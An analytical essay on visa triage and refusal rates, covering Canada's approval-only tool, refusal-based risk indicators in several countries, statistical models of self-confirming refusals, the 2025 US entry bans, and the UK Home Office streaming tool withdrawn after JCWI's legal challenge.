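The department stresses that its software never refuses an application or recommends a refusal. There is a serious argument that a Tier 2 applicant loses nothing when someone else skips the officer's review, since she still gets the review that everybody got before 2018. For visitor records, which let people already in Canada extend their stay, IRCC also says that officers approve most of the files that the tool does not. According to the minister's briefing note, it trains officers to understand that the lack of an automatic approval does not mean they should refuse a file.

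Suppose two countries each have 1,000 applicants, and 98% of each group would comply with the visa conditions. In the past, officers approved 99% of applicants from one country and 90% from the other. A rule then automatically passes applicants through the eligibility stage if their country's past approval rate was at least 99%, and leaves the rest to officers. Eligibility refusals fall from 10 to zero for the favoured country and stay at 100 for the other. Nobody is worse off than before, but because of a nine-point difference in past approval rates, only applicants from the favoured country skip the officers' eligibility review.

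According to IRCC (2022), the system lets the department assess routine files 87% faster. Whether other applicants wait longer depends on whether officers spend the time saved on the remaining files. Tao cites a 2023 audit of applications from spouses living in Canada, which seems to show only a minor difference in processing times between automated and manual cases. This is somewhat reassuring, though the audit covers a different programme.

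Some groups may miss out because they are small. To be 95% confident that officers approve at least 99% of a certain type of file, developers would need about 300 past examples with no refusals. Applicants from a small country, or with an unusual job, may not have 300 past applicants like them. Previous visitors have an easier route, because the department's example of a routine applicant is someone it approved to visit in the past ten years. This makes sense when the department knows that the person came and left. But first-time applicants can't qualify that way, and neither can someone whose only earlier application was mistakenly refused.

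Removing the easy files also changes the mix of files that officers see. Suppose officers would approve 900 of 1,000 applications, and the software removes 500, of which they would have approved 495. They would approve 405 of the remaining 500, so their refusal rate would rise from 10% to 19% even though they judge each file the same way. An officer who notices this may start to treat "not routine" as a reason for suspicion. She would then be counting the same weaknesses twice, once in the file and once in the fact that the software didn't approve it. The impact assessment states that officers see neither the triage rules nor the system's analysis, but Tao points out that an officer who has to assess eligibility can infer that the file is in Tier 2 or 3, though she will occasionally be wrong because of the blind sample.

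The visitor-visa models learn from officers' past decisions, and there are reasons to doubt that those decisions were fair. Bellissimo cites a report on focus groups of the department's own staff, which described widespread internal references to certain African nations as "the dirty 30". Jagannathan's *Canada says a human always decides your visa* recounts how a parliamentary committee investigated in 2022 why approval rates for study permits had fallen as low as 27% among French-speaking Africans, and concluded that racial bias was a factor. Machine learning in triage did not cause that difference, since the Government of Canada lists study-permit triage among the tools with rules written by officers alone. The finding is still relevant because it concerns the kind of decision the visitor-visa models learn from. Jagannathan adds that no comparable independent review has examined whether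 the newer triage produces uneven results, and quotes a lawyer who says applicants have no formal way to challenge their triage classification.

A tool that only approves applications avoids the harm of automatic refusals, but it can still pass on officers' past preferences by giving some groups faster and easier treatment.

### Refusal rates in official rules

Legislators and ministries also use refusals as evidence of risk without machine learning. Britain's withdrawn streaming tool counted refusals among its "adverse events", and Dutch officials have set refusal thresholds for their risk profiles. The wording of such rules determines which refusals count and what consequences they have.

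The European Travel Information and Authorisation System (ETIAS) will require visa-exempt visitors to obtain a permit before travelling to most of the European Union. It is not yet operating. *Europe delays ETIAS travel permit again* (Euronews, 2026) reported in August that the launch had been postponed indefinitely. In October, *ETIAS launch delayed again as border control warns of scam sites* (Corry, 2026) reported that the application portal was still closed, and *ETIAS* (Rowland, 2026) reported that a launch in 2026 had become unlikely.

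Article 33 of the 2018 ETIAS regulation provides for screening rules that compare applicants with risk indicators, built from combinations of age range, sex, nationality, place of residence, education and occupation. The European Commission must define the underlying risks partly from statistics on "abnormal rates of overstaying and refusals of entry" in particular groups. Overstaying is a traveller's conduct, but a refusal of entry is a border guard's decision. The same list includes "abnormal rates of refusals of travel authorisations", which are also official decisions. This item covers only refusals on grounds of security, illegal immigration or epidemic risk, so a refusal for an invalid passport should not count. A match with an indicator sends the application to national officials, who must assess it individually and may not refuse it automatically.

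A 2021 amendment added very similar indicators to the Visa Information System, the EU's database of short-stay visa applications. The corresponding indicator there is abnormal rates of visa refusals due to irregular migration, security or public health risks. In both systems, the law combines outcomes with decisions, as the mixed label above does, but it doesn't set the weight of each.

The United States uses refusal rates to help decide which countries' nationals can visit without a visa under the Visa Waiver Program. A country normally qualifies only if American officers refused less than 3% of its nationals' applications for visitor visas in the previous fiscal year. An alternative test uses a lower average over two years. Congress excluded refusals based on race, sex or disability from the calculation, acknowledging that a refusal may reflect the officer's bias more than the applicant's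 risk. But these refusals can be excluded only if someone identifies them. In 2007 Congress allowed the 3% limit to be waived, with a maximum overstay rate as one possible test. That authority has been suspended since 2009, pending biometric checks on people leaving by air.

Britain and Australia use visa refusals to judge educational institutions. British universities that sponsor foreign students have had to keep the refusal rate for those they sponsor below 10%, and in May 2025 the government proposed lowering the limit to 5%. They must also meet minimum rates for enrolment and course completion, which measure what students did after getting a visa. A university can lower its refusal rate by choosing applicants more carefully, but also by recruiting less in countries whose applicants are often refused, even if its students from those countries behave well. Australia's student visa framework,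 introduced in 2016, rates institutions on a weighted index. Refusals for fraud make up 40% of the index and other refusals 10%, while visa cancellations, overstays and later claims for protection make up the other half. By weighting fraud so heavily, the index at least distinguishes a finding that an applicant deceived the authorities from an officer's doubt about an applicant's plans.

### A person's own refusals

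A refusal can also count against the same person later. Canada requires visitors to state whether Canada or any other country has ever refused them a visa, and Britain asks a similar question, while the American form covers refusals by the United States. Concealing a past refusal on a Canadian application can amount to misrepresentation, which carries a five-year bar, so applicants must keep reporting even a mistaken refusal. In an online discussion that Das and colleagues studied, a pregnant woman whose parents had already been refused wondered whether to apply for them again before the birth, because another refusal "could affect future chances".

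Under the EU's Visa Code, officials must not automatically refuse a new application because of an earlier refusal. They have to assess it on all available information, which includes the earlier refusal, so they can still treat that refusal as evidence of risk.

### When a refusal is good evidence

The practice has a reasonable defence. Visa law usually requires the applicant to satisfy the officer that she meets the conditions, so a lawful refusal correctly records that she did not. If she presented a forged bank statement, that finding is true whether or not she would have gone home on time, and an authority has good reason to keep a record of it. Canada's separate fraud tool, the Integrity Trends Analysis Tool, learns from such cases. According to the minister's briefing note, it looks for files in which officers confirmed an attempt to misuse the system, for example by verifying that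 a document was fraudulent. These labels are much better founded than a general record of refusals, although they exist only where somebody checked.

The defence is weaker when the officer was merely unconvinced. Das and colleagues quote a post about a man who wanted to stop in Canada for about four hours to change planes. He reported having 1,500 Canadian dollars for the stop, but the refusal letter said his finances were insufficient for his purpose of travel. The post gives only one side, and the officer may have had other reasons. But recording this in a database as a refusal on financial grounds doesn't show that the man lacked the money for his journey, let alone that he would have stayed in Canada.

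The best reason for using a refusal in addition to the file is that the officer may know things the file omits. A refusal based only on recorded facts adds nothing, since a later officer can read the same facts, but one based partly on unrecorded evasive answers at interview carries information that would otherwise be lost. In world A, where officers noticed signs that mattered, learning that someone had been refused should raise the estimate of her risk from 9.8% to 20%. In world B, it should leave the estimate at 3%. The authority's records are identical in both worlds, so it can't justify the increase by pointing to the refusals themselves. Even in world A, the right estimate is only 20%, whereas a combined label treats the risk as certain.

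This reply supports judging an applicant by her own past refusal more than by other people's. An officer's impression of one applicant's interview is not information about the next applicant with the same job and nationality. A high refusal rate in a group might mean that its members gave more evasive answers on average, but only if officers were equally strict with every group. Otherwise the rate also reflects how strict officers were with that group.

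A refusal may have been correct when it was made but no longer be relevant. A student refused for lack of savings, for example, may have a well-paid job five years later. Several refusals may also contain less evidence than their number suggests. Suppose Canada refuses a man on doubtful grounds, and a British officer then refuses him mainly because Canada did. A third officer will see two refusals on his record, but the second adds little evidence to the first.

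## How a mistaken refusal confirms itself

A self-confirming refusal is a refusal based on a mistaken belief about risk that persists because of the refusal itself. This can happen when refusing people leaves the authority with no evidence about them, or when the authority counts the refusals as evidence of risk in place of evidence that would correct its belief.

A refusal is self-confirming only if the belief behind it is false and admitting people would probably have exposed the error. Some mistaken refusals persist without fitting this definition. Suppose officers refuse a certain type of applicant because they correctly believe that 20% would overstay. Most of those refusals are mistaken, as in world A, but the belief about risk is true. Or suppose a government bars a country's nationals to put pressure on its rulers. The bar may last for decades, but it never depended on what the travellers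 would do.

### When refusing stops the evidence

In a hypothetical example, a visa authority receives applicants from 1,000 groups, each with a different combination of nationality, age and occupation. In every group 4% would overstay if admitted, but the authority doesn't know this. It admits the first 25 applicants from each group and counts the overstays. If a group's recorded overstay rate is above 10%, the authority refuses all later applicants from that group. Two overstays in 25 is 8% and three is 12%, so a group is excluded if it has three or more.

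The chance of exactly *k* overstays among 25 admissions is

P(k) = C(25, k) × 0.04^k × 0.96^(25 − k),

where C(25, k) is the number of ways to pick *k* people out of 25.

| Overstays among the first 25 | Chance | Recorded rate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36.0% | 0% | Admissions continue |
| 1 | 37.5% | 4% | Admissions continue |
| 2 | 18.8% | 8% | Admissions continue |
| 3 or more | 7.6% | 12% or more | Refused from then on |

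The rule therefore excludes about 76 of the 1,000 groups by chance alone. Their recorded overstay rate averages 13%, more than three times the true rate. If the authority admitted another 75 people from a group with three overstays, the group's recorded rate across all 100 would have a 99% chance of falling to 10% or less. But the authority admits nobody else from the group, so the recorded rate stays at three in 25, or 12%.

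A risky group, in which 20% would overstay, has about a one in ten chance of producing two overstays or fewer in its first 25 admissions, so some risky groups pass. The authority keeps admitting these groups, so it keeps learning about them. If a risky group started with two overstays, the chance that its record is still at or below 10% after 100 admissions is about 2%. The authority therefore eventually identifies nearly all the risky groups that passed, but none of the safe groups it wrongly excluded. If there were 50 risky groups alongside the 1,000 safe ones, it would end up excluding nearly all of the 50 and at least 76 of the 1,000, so most of the excluded groups would be safe.

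This asymmetry depends on the authority reviewing the groups it admits. Each review can also exclude safe groups by chance, but later reviews add few of these mistakes. A second review after 50 admissions would exclude only about four more safe groups per 1,000, because results vary less in a larger sample. If the authority waited for 100 admissions before its first review, it would exclude about two safe groups per 1,000 instead of 76. Small nationalities are therefore much more exposed to mistaken exclusion than large ones, although a large nationality can also contain small groups if the screening rule divides it finely enough.

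Causes other than bad luck can also make a mistaken refusal confirm itself. *Algorithmic Censoring in Dynamic Learning Systems* (Chien, Roberts and Ustun, 2023) uses the term "censoring" for when a system rejects everyone with certain features in every later round and so never observes their outcomes. The paper describes four causes: unrepresentative starting data, data of uneven quality, a change in the approval criteria, and a change in the population. Uneven quality matters a good deal at borders, where departures can go unrecorded. If 4% of a group overstay and the exit system misses 7% of the departures of those who leave on time, the recorded overstay rate is 0.04 + 0.96 × 0.07 = 10.7%. Larger samples hurt this group because they make the recorded rate more certain to exceed 10%. A temporary crackdown can also have permanent effects. In one of the paper's simulations, a single change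 to the model at the start led every later version to reject the same group.

Censoring is a wider concept than self-confirming refusal because it includes groups that the system is right to reject. As with worlds A and B, nobody can tell from the system's own data whether it rejected a group rightly or wrongly. Chien and colleagues also point to individuals caught in the same way. About 26 million American consumers need a loan to build a credit history, but lenders turn them down because they have no history. A first-time traveller whom officers refuse because she has never travelled is in much the same position.

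### When the refusal becomes the evidence

An authority can also make the error permanent while admitting plenty of people, if it measures risk by its own refusals. Suppose officers refuse a share *u* of a group's applicants when the group is unflagged, and a larger share *f* when it carries a risk flag. The authority flags a group for the coming year if last year's refusal rate, *r*, was above a threshold *t*. Next year's refusal rate is then

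*f* if *r* > *t*, and *u* if *r* ≤ *t*.

| Threshold | A group that starts unflagged | A group that starts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| *t* below *u* | Gains the flag and keeps it | Keeps the flag |
| *t* at or above *u*, but below *f* | Stays unflagged | Keeps the flag |
| *t* at or above *f* | Stays unflagged | Loses the flag for good |

In the middle row, the rule determines a group's present status entirely from its past status, without using the true overstay rate.

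Suppose officers refuse 10% of applicants from unflagged countries and 40% from flagged ones, and the authority flags a country for the next year if its refusal rate is above 25%. Take two unflagged countries whose nationals would overstay at the same rate of 4%. One year a gang sells forged bank statements in one of them, and officers refuse 30% of its applicants. The authority flags the country, and the next year officers refuse 40%. Police break up the gang, but the flag stays because the refusal rate is still above 25%. Ten years later officers still refuse 40% of applicants from this country and 10% from the other.

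The refusal rate rises from 10% to 30% to 40% and then stops. An auditor looking for rates that climb every year would find a flat line and might conclude that there was no feedback loop. For rates to keep climbing, officers would have to respond to each rise with a further rise of at least the same size. If they refuse 8% on the merits and add half of the previous year's refusal rate, the rate goes from 8% to 12%, 14% and 15%, and settles at 16%. The loop has doubled the number of refusals, even though the rate no longer rises. If they added the whole of the previous year's rate, it would rise by eight percentage points a year until it approached 100%.

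A small group can escape this loop by chance. With ten applicants a year, an unflagged group has a 7% chance of crossing the threshold in any year and a flagged one has a 17% chance of dropping back below it, so the group would spend about 30% of the time flagged. With 100 applicants a year, a flagged group has only about a one in 800 chance of dropping back. Under the flag rule, large groups therefore tend to stay flagged longest, unlike under the rule that judges groups on 25 admissions, which is hardest on small groups.

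The two cases also need different remedies. An authority that refuses everyone in a group can get new outcomes only by admitting some of them. An authority that uses the flag rule still admits 60% of flagged applicants and may already have records of their departures. It could compare their overstay rate with that of unflagged visitors, though it would have to allow for the stricter scrutiny that the flagged visitors had passed. Britain's withdrawn streaming tool is an example of the second case.

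### Four related ideas

In 1948 the sociologist Robert Merton described the self-fulfilling prophecy, using the example of depositors who wrongly believe that a sound bank is failing, rush to withdraw their money, and so make it fail. A self-confirming refusal differs because the belief about overstaying remains false, since the people refused would still have gone home. It would become a case of Merton's prophecy only if the strictness changed how people behaved, for instance if visitors overstayed because they expected never to get another visa. The flag rule combines both ideas. A forecast that officers will refuse 40% of a flagged group comes true because of the flag, while the belief about overstaying that the flag supposedly reflects remains false.

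Self-confirming equilibrium, which the economists Drew Fudenberg and David Levine introduced in 1993, is a closer parallel. In such an equilibrium, each player's beliefs fit everything the player observes but may be wrong about what would happen after moves that nobody makes. An authority that has stopped admitting a group is in this situation, since nothing it sees can contradict its belief about that group. The parallel is weaker for the flag rule, because the authority does observe visitors from flagged groups but leaves their conduct out of the calculation.

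In 2018 Ensign and colleagues described runaway feedback loops in predictive policing. Police discover crimes where they patrol, and software then sends more patrols to places with more discovered crimes. Wei (2020) notes in *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* that statistical reweighting can correct this. Unlike patrols, which generate records of the conduct that police want to predict, refusals prevent such records. The policing loop can also keep concentrating patrols in one district, while the flag rule settles at *f*.

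In 2020, Perdomo and colleagues coined the term "performative prediction" for predictions that influence what they predict. A bank that charges a borrower more because it expects a default makes the default more likely. Valdrighi and colleagues include this kind of response in their model of repeated decisions, in which a rejection can alter an applicant's later circumstances. A refusal can confirm itself even if the applicants stay exactly as they were, because only the authority's information has changed. Perdomo and colleagues call a model stable if it remains the best fit to the data that its own use produces, and the flag rule meets this test. If the label is a refusal, predicted rates of 40% for flagged groups and 10% for unflagged ones are exactly right, so a test of the model's accuracy would show no error.

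### Research on one-sided learning

Computer scientists call the missing-evidence problem "apple tasting", after a paper by Helmbold, Littlestone and Long. A learner must accept or reject each item in a series, and finds out whether an item was good only after accepting it. Someone who tastes only good-looking apples will eventually discover that some of them taste bad, but will never learn that an ugly variety tastes good.

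Denrell and March found the same asymmetry in a 2001 study of organisations. They called it the hot stove effect, after a cat that burns itself on a hot stove and then avoids cold stoves as well. People and firms repeat what has gone well and drop what has gone badly, so they correct their overestimates but not their underestimates. This creates a bias against options with variable results, even if they are good on average, because they are more likely to start badly.

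Wei asks when it makes sense to stop learning. In this model, all applicants look alike. The decision-maker gains 1 − *c* from each admission that goes well, loses *c* from each that goes badly, and gets nothing from a refusal. For an authority that tolerates an overstay rate of up to 10%, *c* is 0.9, so one overstay does as much harm as nine compliant visits do good. Wei also discounts later applicants, so each counts slightly less than the one before. The best policy is to admit applicants as long as the expected total from continuing is positive, and after that to refuse everyone, which leaves the estimate of the overstay rate permanently unchanged.

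A self-confirming refusal can therefore be rational for an authority that cares mostly about the near future. But the same model counts against the rule in the 25-admissions example. Wei proves that the best cut-off is more lenient when the decision-maker has seen few outcomes, because there is more to learn, whereas that rule applies the same 10% after 25 admissions as after 2,500. Suppose a group has three overstays in 25 admissions, and the authority plans to admit 25 more before making a final decision. In Wei's model, this plan has a positive expected value if each applicant counts for 1% less than the one before, and a negative expected value if each counts for 5% less. If later applicants count as much as earlier ones, the policies that do best over the long run never reduce the chance of admission to zero. The model leaves out the harm to the people refused. Wei sets the value of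 a refusal at zero because its real value depends on outcomes that nobody observes.

In simulations by Chien and colleagues, retraining a model on new data did little on its own to correct a mistaken exclusion. The simulated lender retrained its model over twelve rounds, each with 100 new applicants as well as people applying again. The researchers created the exclusion by removing every good borrower of one group from the initial data. In most versions of the simulation, this group made up 15% of applicants. Across eight versions, retraining alone left the group's approval rate between 0% and 2.7%, compared with 33.5% to 65.5% when nothing was removed from the data.

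The excluding models also looked better than they were. Chien and colleagues measured how well each model ranked good borrowers above bad ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. In one version, the excluding model scored 0.795 on the borrowers whose outcomes the lender could see, but only 0.671 on a fair sample of everyone. The model that started with complete data scored 0.779 and 0.777 on the same two groups. In all eight versions, the excluding model did better on the visible cases and worse on the full population, so a lender that chose between the two models using its own records would have picked the wrong one. Because Chien and colleagues built the exclusion in by hand, their results are good evidence that retraining doesn't repair it, but can't show how often it arises in practice.

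### A case without software: the American entry restrictions

A US entry ban tests the definition in a case where the decisions are political and no algorithm is involved. In June 2025 President Trump barred nationals of 12 countries from entry, with some exceptions, and partly barred those of seven more. His proclamation, *Restricting the Entry of Foreign Nationals To Protect the United States* (Federal Register, 2025), cites overstay rates for 15 of the 19 countries. For Chad, it gives a rate of 49.54% among business and tourist visitors and refers to "a blatant disregard for United States immigration laws".

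U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *Entry/Exit Overstay Report* (2025) gives the entry counts behind these percentages. Chad's rate for fiscal year 2023 comes from 761 entries, of which 377 ended in an overstay. The report counts entries, not people, so someone who came three times appears three times. It also includes figures for fiscal year 2024, which ended eight months before the ban. The agency did not publish them until July 2025, a month after the ban.

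| Country and type of visa | Overstays in fiscal 2023 | Overstays in fiscal 2024 | Status from January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chad, visitors | 377 of 761 (49.54%) | 284 of 991 (28.66%) | Still barred |
| Equatorial Guinea, students and exchange visitors | 233 of 332 (70.18%) | 127 of 216 (58.80%) | Still barred |
| Laos, visitors | 660 of 1,898 (34.77%) | 530 of 1,870 (28.34%) | Partial bar made full |
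| Burundi, visitors | 124 of 808 (15.35%) | 43 of 800 (5.38%) | Still barred |
| Turkmenistan, visitors | 142 of 925 (15.35%) | 320 of 2,014 (15.89%) | Bar on visitors lifted |

With 761 entries, chance could move Chad's rate by three or four percentage points either way, but not by the 21 points it fell in a year. Travellers may have behaved differently, or consular officers may have approved different travellers. The measurement may also have changed, since the agency says it now accounts better for extensions and changes of status. *An Analysis of the DHS Overstay Reports* (2025), a critical study by the National Foundation for American Policy, argues that the published rates are only upper limits because they include people whose departure the system missed. It notes that the rate of suspected overstays still in the country, among business and tourist visitors, fell from 6.94% to 3.87%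 over 15 months as records were updated. It also cites university groups who say that consular officers use the country rates when they refuse students or examine them more closely. If so, a high rate can reduce the next year's admissions even without a ban.

The ban removes most of the data that could change these figures. It exempts current visa holders, permanent residents, diplomats, athletes at major events, and people whose travel is considered by officials to be in the national interest. But old visas expire, the overstay report leaves out diplomats, and athletes traveling with a team reveal little about ordinary tourists. For Burundi, the partial ban still allows temporary visas except those for visitors, students and exchange visitors. In fiscal 2023, those remaining categories contained 11 entries from Burundi, four of which ended in an overstay, which is a smaller sample than the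 25 admissions that led to the exclusion of 76 safe groups.

The White House's second proclamation, *Restricting and Limiting the Entry of Foreign Nationals to Protect the Security*, extended the restrictions starting in January 2026. It kept the bars on Chad and Burundi without mentioning their newer overstay rates. Burundi's newer rate of 5.38% was below those for visitors from Kenya (9.04%) and Ghana (8.06%), which neither proclamation restricts. One stated aim is to get foreign governments to help reduce their nationals' overstay rates, but a country whose nationals can no longer visit has hardly any way to show a lower rate.

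The government can reasonably answer that overstay rates were only one factor. The proclamations also cite terrorism, unreliable civil documents and governments that refuse to take back their nationals. Mali was listed because of armed conflict, with no overstay rate cited. Turkmenistan's visitors regained access because its government had improved its identity documents and information sharing, even though their overstay rate had risen slightly. The secretary of state must review the restrictions every 180 days, so they can be lifted, but this depends mainly on what governments do and much less on what travellers would do if admitted. Supporters also expect fewer overstayers, and they are very likely right. The Center for Immigration Studies, a think tank that favours lower immigration, makes this prediction in *Trump Supersizes the Entry Ban*. A ban in fiscal 2023 would have prevented 377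 overstays by visitors from Chad and 384 visits that ended on time.

The case therefore clearly fits one part of the definition, because refusing visitors stops new evidence from coming in. It fits the other part, that the belief is mistaken, only in places. The belief may be correct for Chad, where even the lower rate is more than ten times the average for countries whose nationals need visas. For Burundi, the government's own figures suggest that its belief about visitors was out of date within a year. The wider ban was still in force on 1 September 2026, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *A Guide to Trump's Travel Ban and Visa Pause, by Country*, and The Rio Times' *US Entry Ban on Mali Explained* (2026) reported at the end of October that it still applied to Malians.

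### What breaks the loop by accident

An authority may escape a self-confirming refusal without planning to, when an applicant wins an appeal, an officer departs from the rule, or the government changes policy. How much each of these helps depends on the kind of loop.

Appeals are the weakest check on mistaken refusals. Each success adds only one admitted person, and successes can be rare. In the American figures for refusals over doubtful intent to return, about one finding in 250 is reversed. At that rate, a closed group with 1,000 refusals a year would gain four admissions annually and need more than six years to collect another 25 outcomes. The flag rule is even harder to correct through appeals. They would have to overturn 15 of every 40 refusals to bring a refusal rate of 40% down to 25%, and the authority would have to correct its statistics each time.

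When a group is large, officers who disagree with a mistaken refusal rule can help correct it quickly. Suppose a closed group has three overstays in 25 on file and 500 applicants a year, and officers admit 5% of them despite the rule, producing 25 new outcomes a year. If the group is safe, there is a 92% chance that the overstay rate in its combined record will fall to 10% or below after one year. With 20 applicants a year, collecting the same number of outcomes would take 25 years. The calculation assumes that the admitted applicants are typical of the group, but officers are more likely to admit those with the strongest files, whose good conduct is weaker evidence about the rest. Under the flag rule, a few dissenting officers change nothing, because together they would have to undo half of the flag's effect before the refusal rate fell to the threshold.

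A change of policy is the strongest of the three, because it can reopen a whole group at once. If the authority in the flag example ignored its flags for one year, refusals would fall to 10% and the country would stay unflagged afterwards, since the unflagged state is as stable as the flagged one. If the 76 excluded safe groups were each given a fresh trial of 25 admissions, about six would fail again by chance and the other 70 would no longer be excluded.

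But policy changes come at unpredictable times and for reasons that may have little to do with risk. In January 2026 the American government stopped issuing immigrant visas, which allow permanent residence, to nationals of 75 countries, saying they were likely to rely on public benefits. A federal judge struck this down in August. According to PBS News' *Federal judge vacates Trump policy that suspended processing of immigration visas* (2026), the judge ruled that the secretary of state had exceeded his authority by requiring refusals "without any basis in law". The ruling therefore did not depend on whether the government was right about those applicants.

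## The British streaming tool and other systems withdrawn after challenge

From 2015 to August 2020, the Home Office used a program called the streaming tool to rate visa applications green, amber or red. Applicants of listed nationalities got a red rating automatically, and a nationality could be listed partly because officers had often refused its applicants. A charity, the Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, challenged the tool in court with the help of Foxglove, a non-profit that campaigns on technology. The Home Office withdrew the tool before a judge heard the case, so no court decided whether it was lawful.

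### How the tool rated applications

David Bolt, then the chief inspector of borders, examined the tool in two inspections. *An inspection of entry clearance processing operations in Croydon and Istanbul* (Bolt, 2017) describes a decision tree of yes/no questions, which staff updated with data on known abuses such as breaches of visa conditions. When someone temporarily deleted one question, the tool rated some applications amber that it would normally have rated green. By the time of *An inspection of the Home Office's Network Consolidation Programme* (Bolt, 2020), the tool was a database that gave scores for nationality, age, occupation, sponsor, travel history and reason for travel. It also scored the "immigration harm" that enforcement staff had recorded among similar applicants in the previous 12 months.

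The colours reflected both an applicant's risk and the expected decision. Green meant low risk, usually with evidence that the applicant had complied before. Red meant high risk, and the Home Office also described red applications as having "a greater likelihood of refusal". Its internal guidance listed previous refusals and approval rates among the "building blocks" of streaming.

According to UK Human Rights Blog's *Government Scraps Immigration "Streaming Tool" before Judicial Review* (2020), a listed nationality meant an automatic red rating, and any other nationality could still contribute to a red or amber rating. A nationality could be listed because of a high number of "adverse events", which included visa refusals as well as overstaying and unauthorised work. The Home Office did not reveal how much weight each factor carried.

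The colour determined how much time an officer had for each application. The daily target in Croydon was 75 green visit applications, 35 amber or 25 red, which allows about six, twelve and seventeen minutes each in a seven-hour day. Officers needed a manager's agreement to approve a red application, or to refuse a green one without further checks or adverse information, so following the colour was quicker than departing from it.

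The Home Office also used officers' decisions to judge how well the tool worked. In September 2018 an internal review found that officers had approved 65% of red applications from India and 88% of amber ones, and concluded that the criteria "could be tighter". Guidance likewise said that if staff were refining the tool properly, officers should refuse very few green applications. This is a reasonable way to check whether a sorting tool saves work, but a poor way to check whether it identifies risk, because the colours appear more accurate the more closely officers follow them.

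### Approval rates by colour

| Applications | Green approved | Amber approved | Red approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visit visas, Croydon, January and February 2017 | 96.36% | 81.08% | 48.59% |
| Indian applications, reviewed September 2018 | – | 88% | 65% |
| African visitor visas, August 2019 | 99.5% | – | 55% |

UK Human Rights Blog gives approval rates of about 99.5% for green and 48.59% for red. Both figures are real, but they come from different years and different groups of applicants. The gap was 47.8 percentage points in the 2017 figures and 44.5 in the 2019 figures, so the blog's pair overstates it only slightly. Neither year's gap covers applications worldwide. In 2017, Croydon decided visit applications lodged in much of Europe and in Algiers, Rabat, Tunis and St Petersburg.

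Red applications made up 27% of the 23,643 applications in the Croydon figures but about 74% of the refusals. Among people applying to settle in Britain, however, Croydon officers approved a higher share of red applications (72.22%) than amber ones (62.5%). Bolt gives no counts for these percentages, which could come from as few as 18 red and eight amber applications, so they are weak evidence.

### The legal claim

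JCWI argued that the tool discriminated by race, which includes nationality under the Equality Act 2010. It relied on sections 13 and 29, according to Monckton Chambers' *Nikolaus Grubeck and Ciar McAndrew act for JCWI in successful challenge* (2020), a summary by the charity's barristers. Section 13 defines direct discrimination as treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic, and section 29 prohibits discrimination in public functions. The Home Office had admitted in a letter to Foxglove that nationality was one of the factors the tool used. JCWI said that applicants of listed nationalities faced more scepticism, waited longer and were refused more often.

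The Act has an exception, however, that lets a minister authorise officials to examine applications from particular nationalities more rigorously. If a red rating only sent the file for a closer look, the exception might have covered it. JCWI therefore had to show that the ratings also influenced the final decision, an effect the minister had not authorised.

JCWI and Foxglove argued that the tool encouraged confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. They said an officer who saw a red rating would give more weight to the weaknesses in the file than to its strengths, and they pointed to the approval rates and to Bolt's first inspection. According to UK Human Rights Blog, they cited Bolt as finding that the tool had become "a de facto decision-making tool". Bolt had written only that there was a risk of this, and he was particularly concerned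 about green applications, which officers might approve without much thought.

Bolt found some evidence that the ratings influenced decisions. When inspectors disputed certain decisions, managers appeared to use the colour to justify them. In November 2016 officers in Istanbul each averaged 137 decisions a day, or little more than three minutes per decision, which left hardly any time to question a rating. At his second inspection, staff at each centre expressed some concern about relying too much on the tool. But Bolt also watched an officer approve two linked red applications once satisfied about the applicants' work, income and plans, and Bolt was confident that red did not mean automatic refusal.

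The Home Office had rejected the criticism in its 2017 response to Bolt, saying that officers had to assess every application against the immigration rules whatever its colour, and that managers sampled decisions of all colours and made a daily random check. Later evidence somewhat supports JCWI. In *An inspection of visit visa operations* (Neal, 2023), by Bolt's successor, a manager recalls that under the old system "red was refuse and green was issue". That description was not literally true, since officers in Croydon had approved almost half of red applications, but it suggests that at least one manager saw the colours as more than a way to distribute work.

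JCWI also argued that the tool was irrational, a ground on which English courts can strike down official decisions whose reasoning makes no sense. The argument had four steps:

1. A refusal counted as an adverse event.
2. Adverse events could put a nationality on the list or keep it there.
3. Applicants of a listed nationality automatically got a red rating.
4. Officers refused more people because their applications were red.

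If all four were true, the tool could treat a nationality as high risk merely because it had done so before. JCWI's objection was that the Home Office counted the effects of its own ratings as new evidence for them, so JCWI didn't need to know what any refused applicant would have done.

Overstaying and illegal working might have kept some of these nationalities on the list anyway, but only the Home Office had the figures. Even if many of the refusals were justified, that would not be a reason to count the additional refusals that the ratings had caused.

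The blog compares the tool to reinforcement learning, in which software improves its choices by trial and error. But simpler systems, such as a decision tree or a table of scores, can produce the same loop if somebody updates the list using past refusals.

Finally, Foxglove argued that the Home Office had not carried out a data protection impact assessment, which the law requires before some risky uses of personal data. Failing to do so would have been a breach even if every rating had been accurate.

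### Why the difference in approval rates does not prove a loop

The approval rates are relevant only to the fourth step of JCWI's argument, and they don't prove or disprove it. Suppose half of the red applications have missing or contradictory documents and none of the green ones do. Officers who never saw the colours might then approve about half of the reds and nearly all of the greens. Now suppose the tool assigns colours at random and officers refuse half of the reds only because they are red. The approval rates would be much the same, even though the colours would be causing the refusals instead of identifying weak applications.

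Even if the colour affects decisions, it may not create a loop. As with the flag rule, a red rating keeps a nationality on the list only if it raises the refusal rate from below the threshold to above it. If the threshold were 25% and the rating added ten percentage points, a nationality with a refusal rate of 20% without the rating would stay on the list because of it. One at 10% would come off the list, and one at 40% would stay on anyway. An analyst can't tell from the combined approval rates for all red applications which nationalities stayed on the British list only because of the rating. That would require refusal rates for each nationality over time, the rule for listing, and an estimate of what officers would have decided without seeing the colour.

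There is therefore good evidence that the Home Office had a rule that could produce a loop, and it is plausible that the loop affected some nationalities. It is not known how many nationalities it affected or how many people officers refused as a result.

### What the withdrawal settled

Before the withdrawal, the Home Office said the tool was "only used to allocate applications, not to decide them", in a statement quoted by EIN, the Electronic Immigration Network. Computer Weekly's *Immigrants' rights campaigners take Home Office to court over visa algorithm* reported that JCWI wanted the court to declare the tool unlawful and stop its use.

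On 3 August 2020 government lawyers wrote to Foxglove that the Home Office would stop using the tool "pending a redesign of the process", and the suspension took effect that week. The redesign would consider unconscious bias and the use of nationality, and the Home Office promised to carry out and disclose equality and data protection assessments of any new system. Its lawyers denied that the tool was discriminatory, and the department said in a further statement, reported in EIN's *Home Office suspends use of digital streaming tool for visa applications*, that it did not accept JCWI's allegations. JCWI replied that the decision "effectively concedes the claim", and Foxglove's *Home Office says it will abandon its racist visa algorithm* called the case the first successful judicial review of a British government algorithm.

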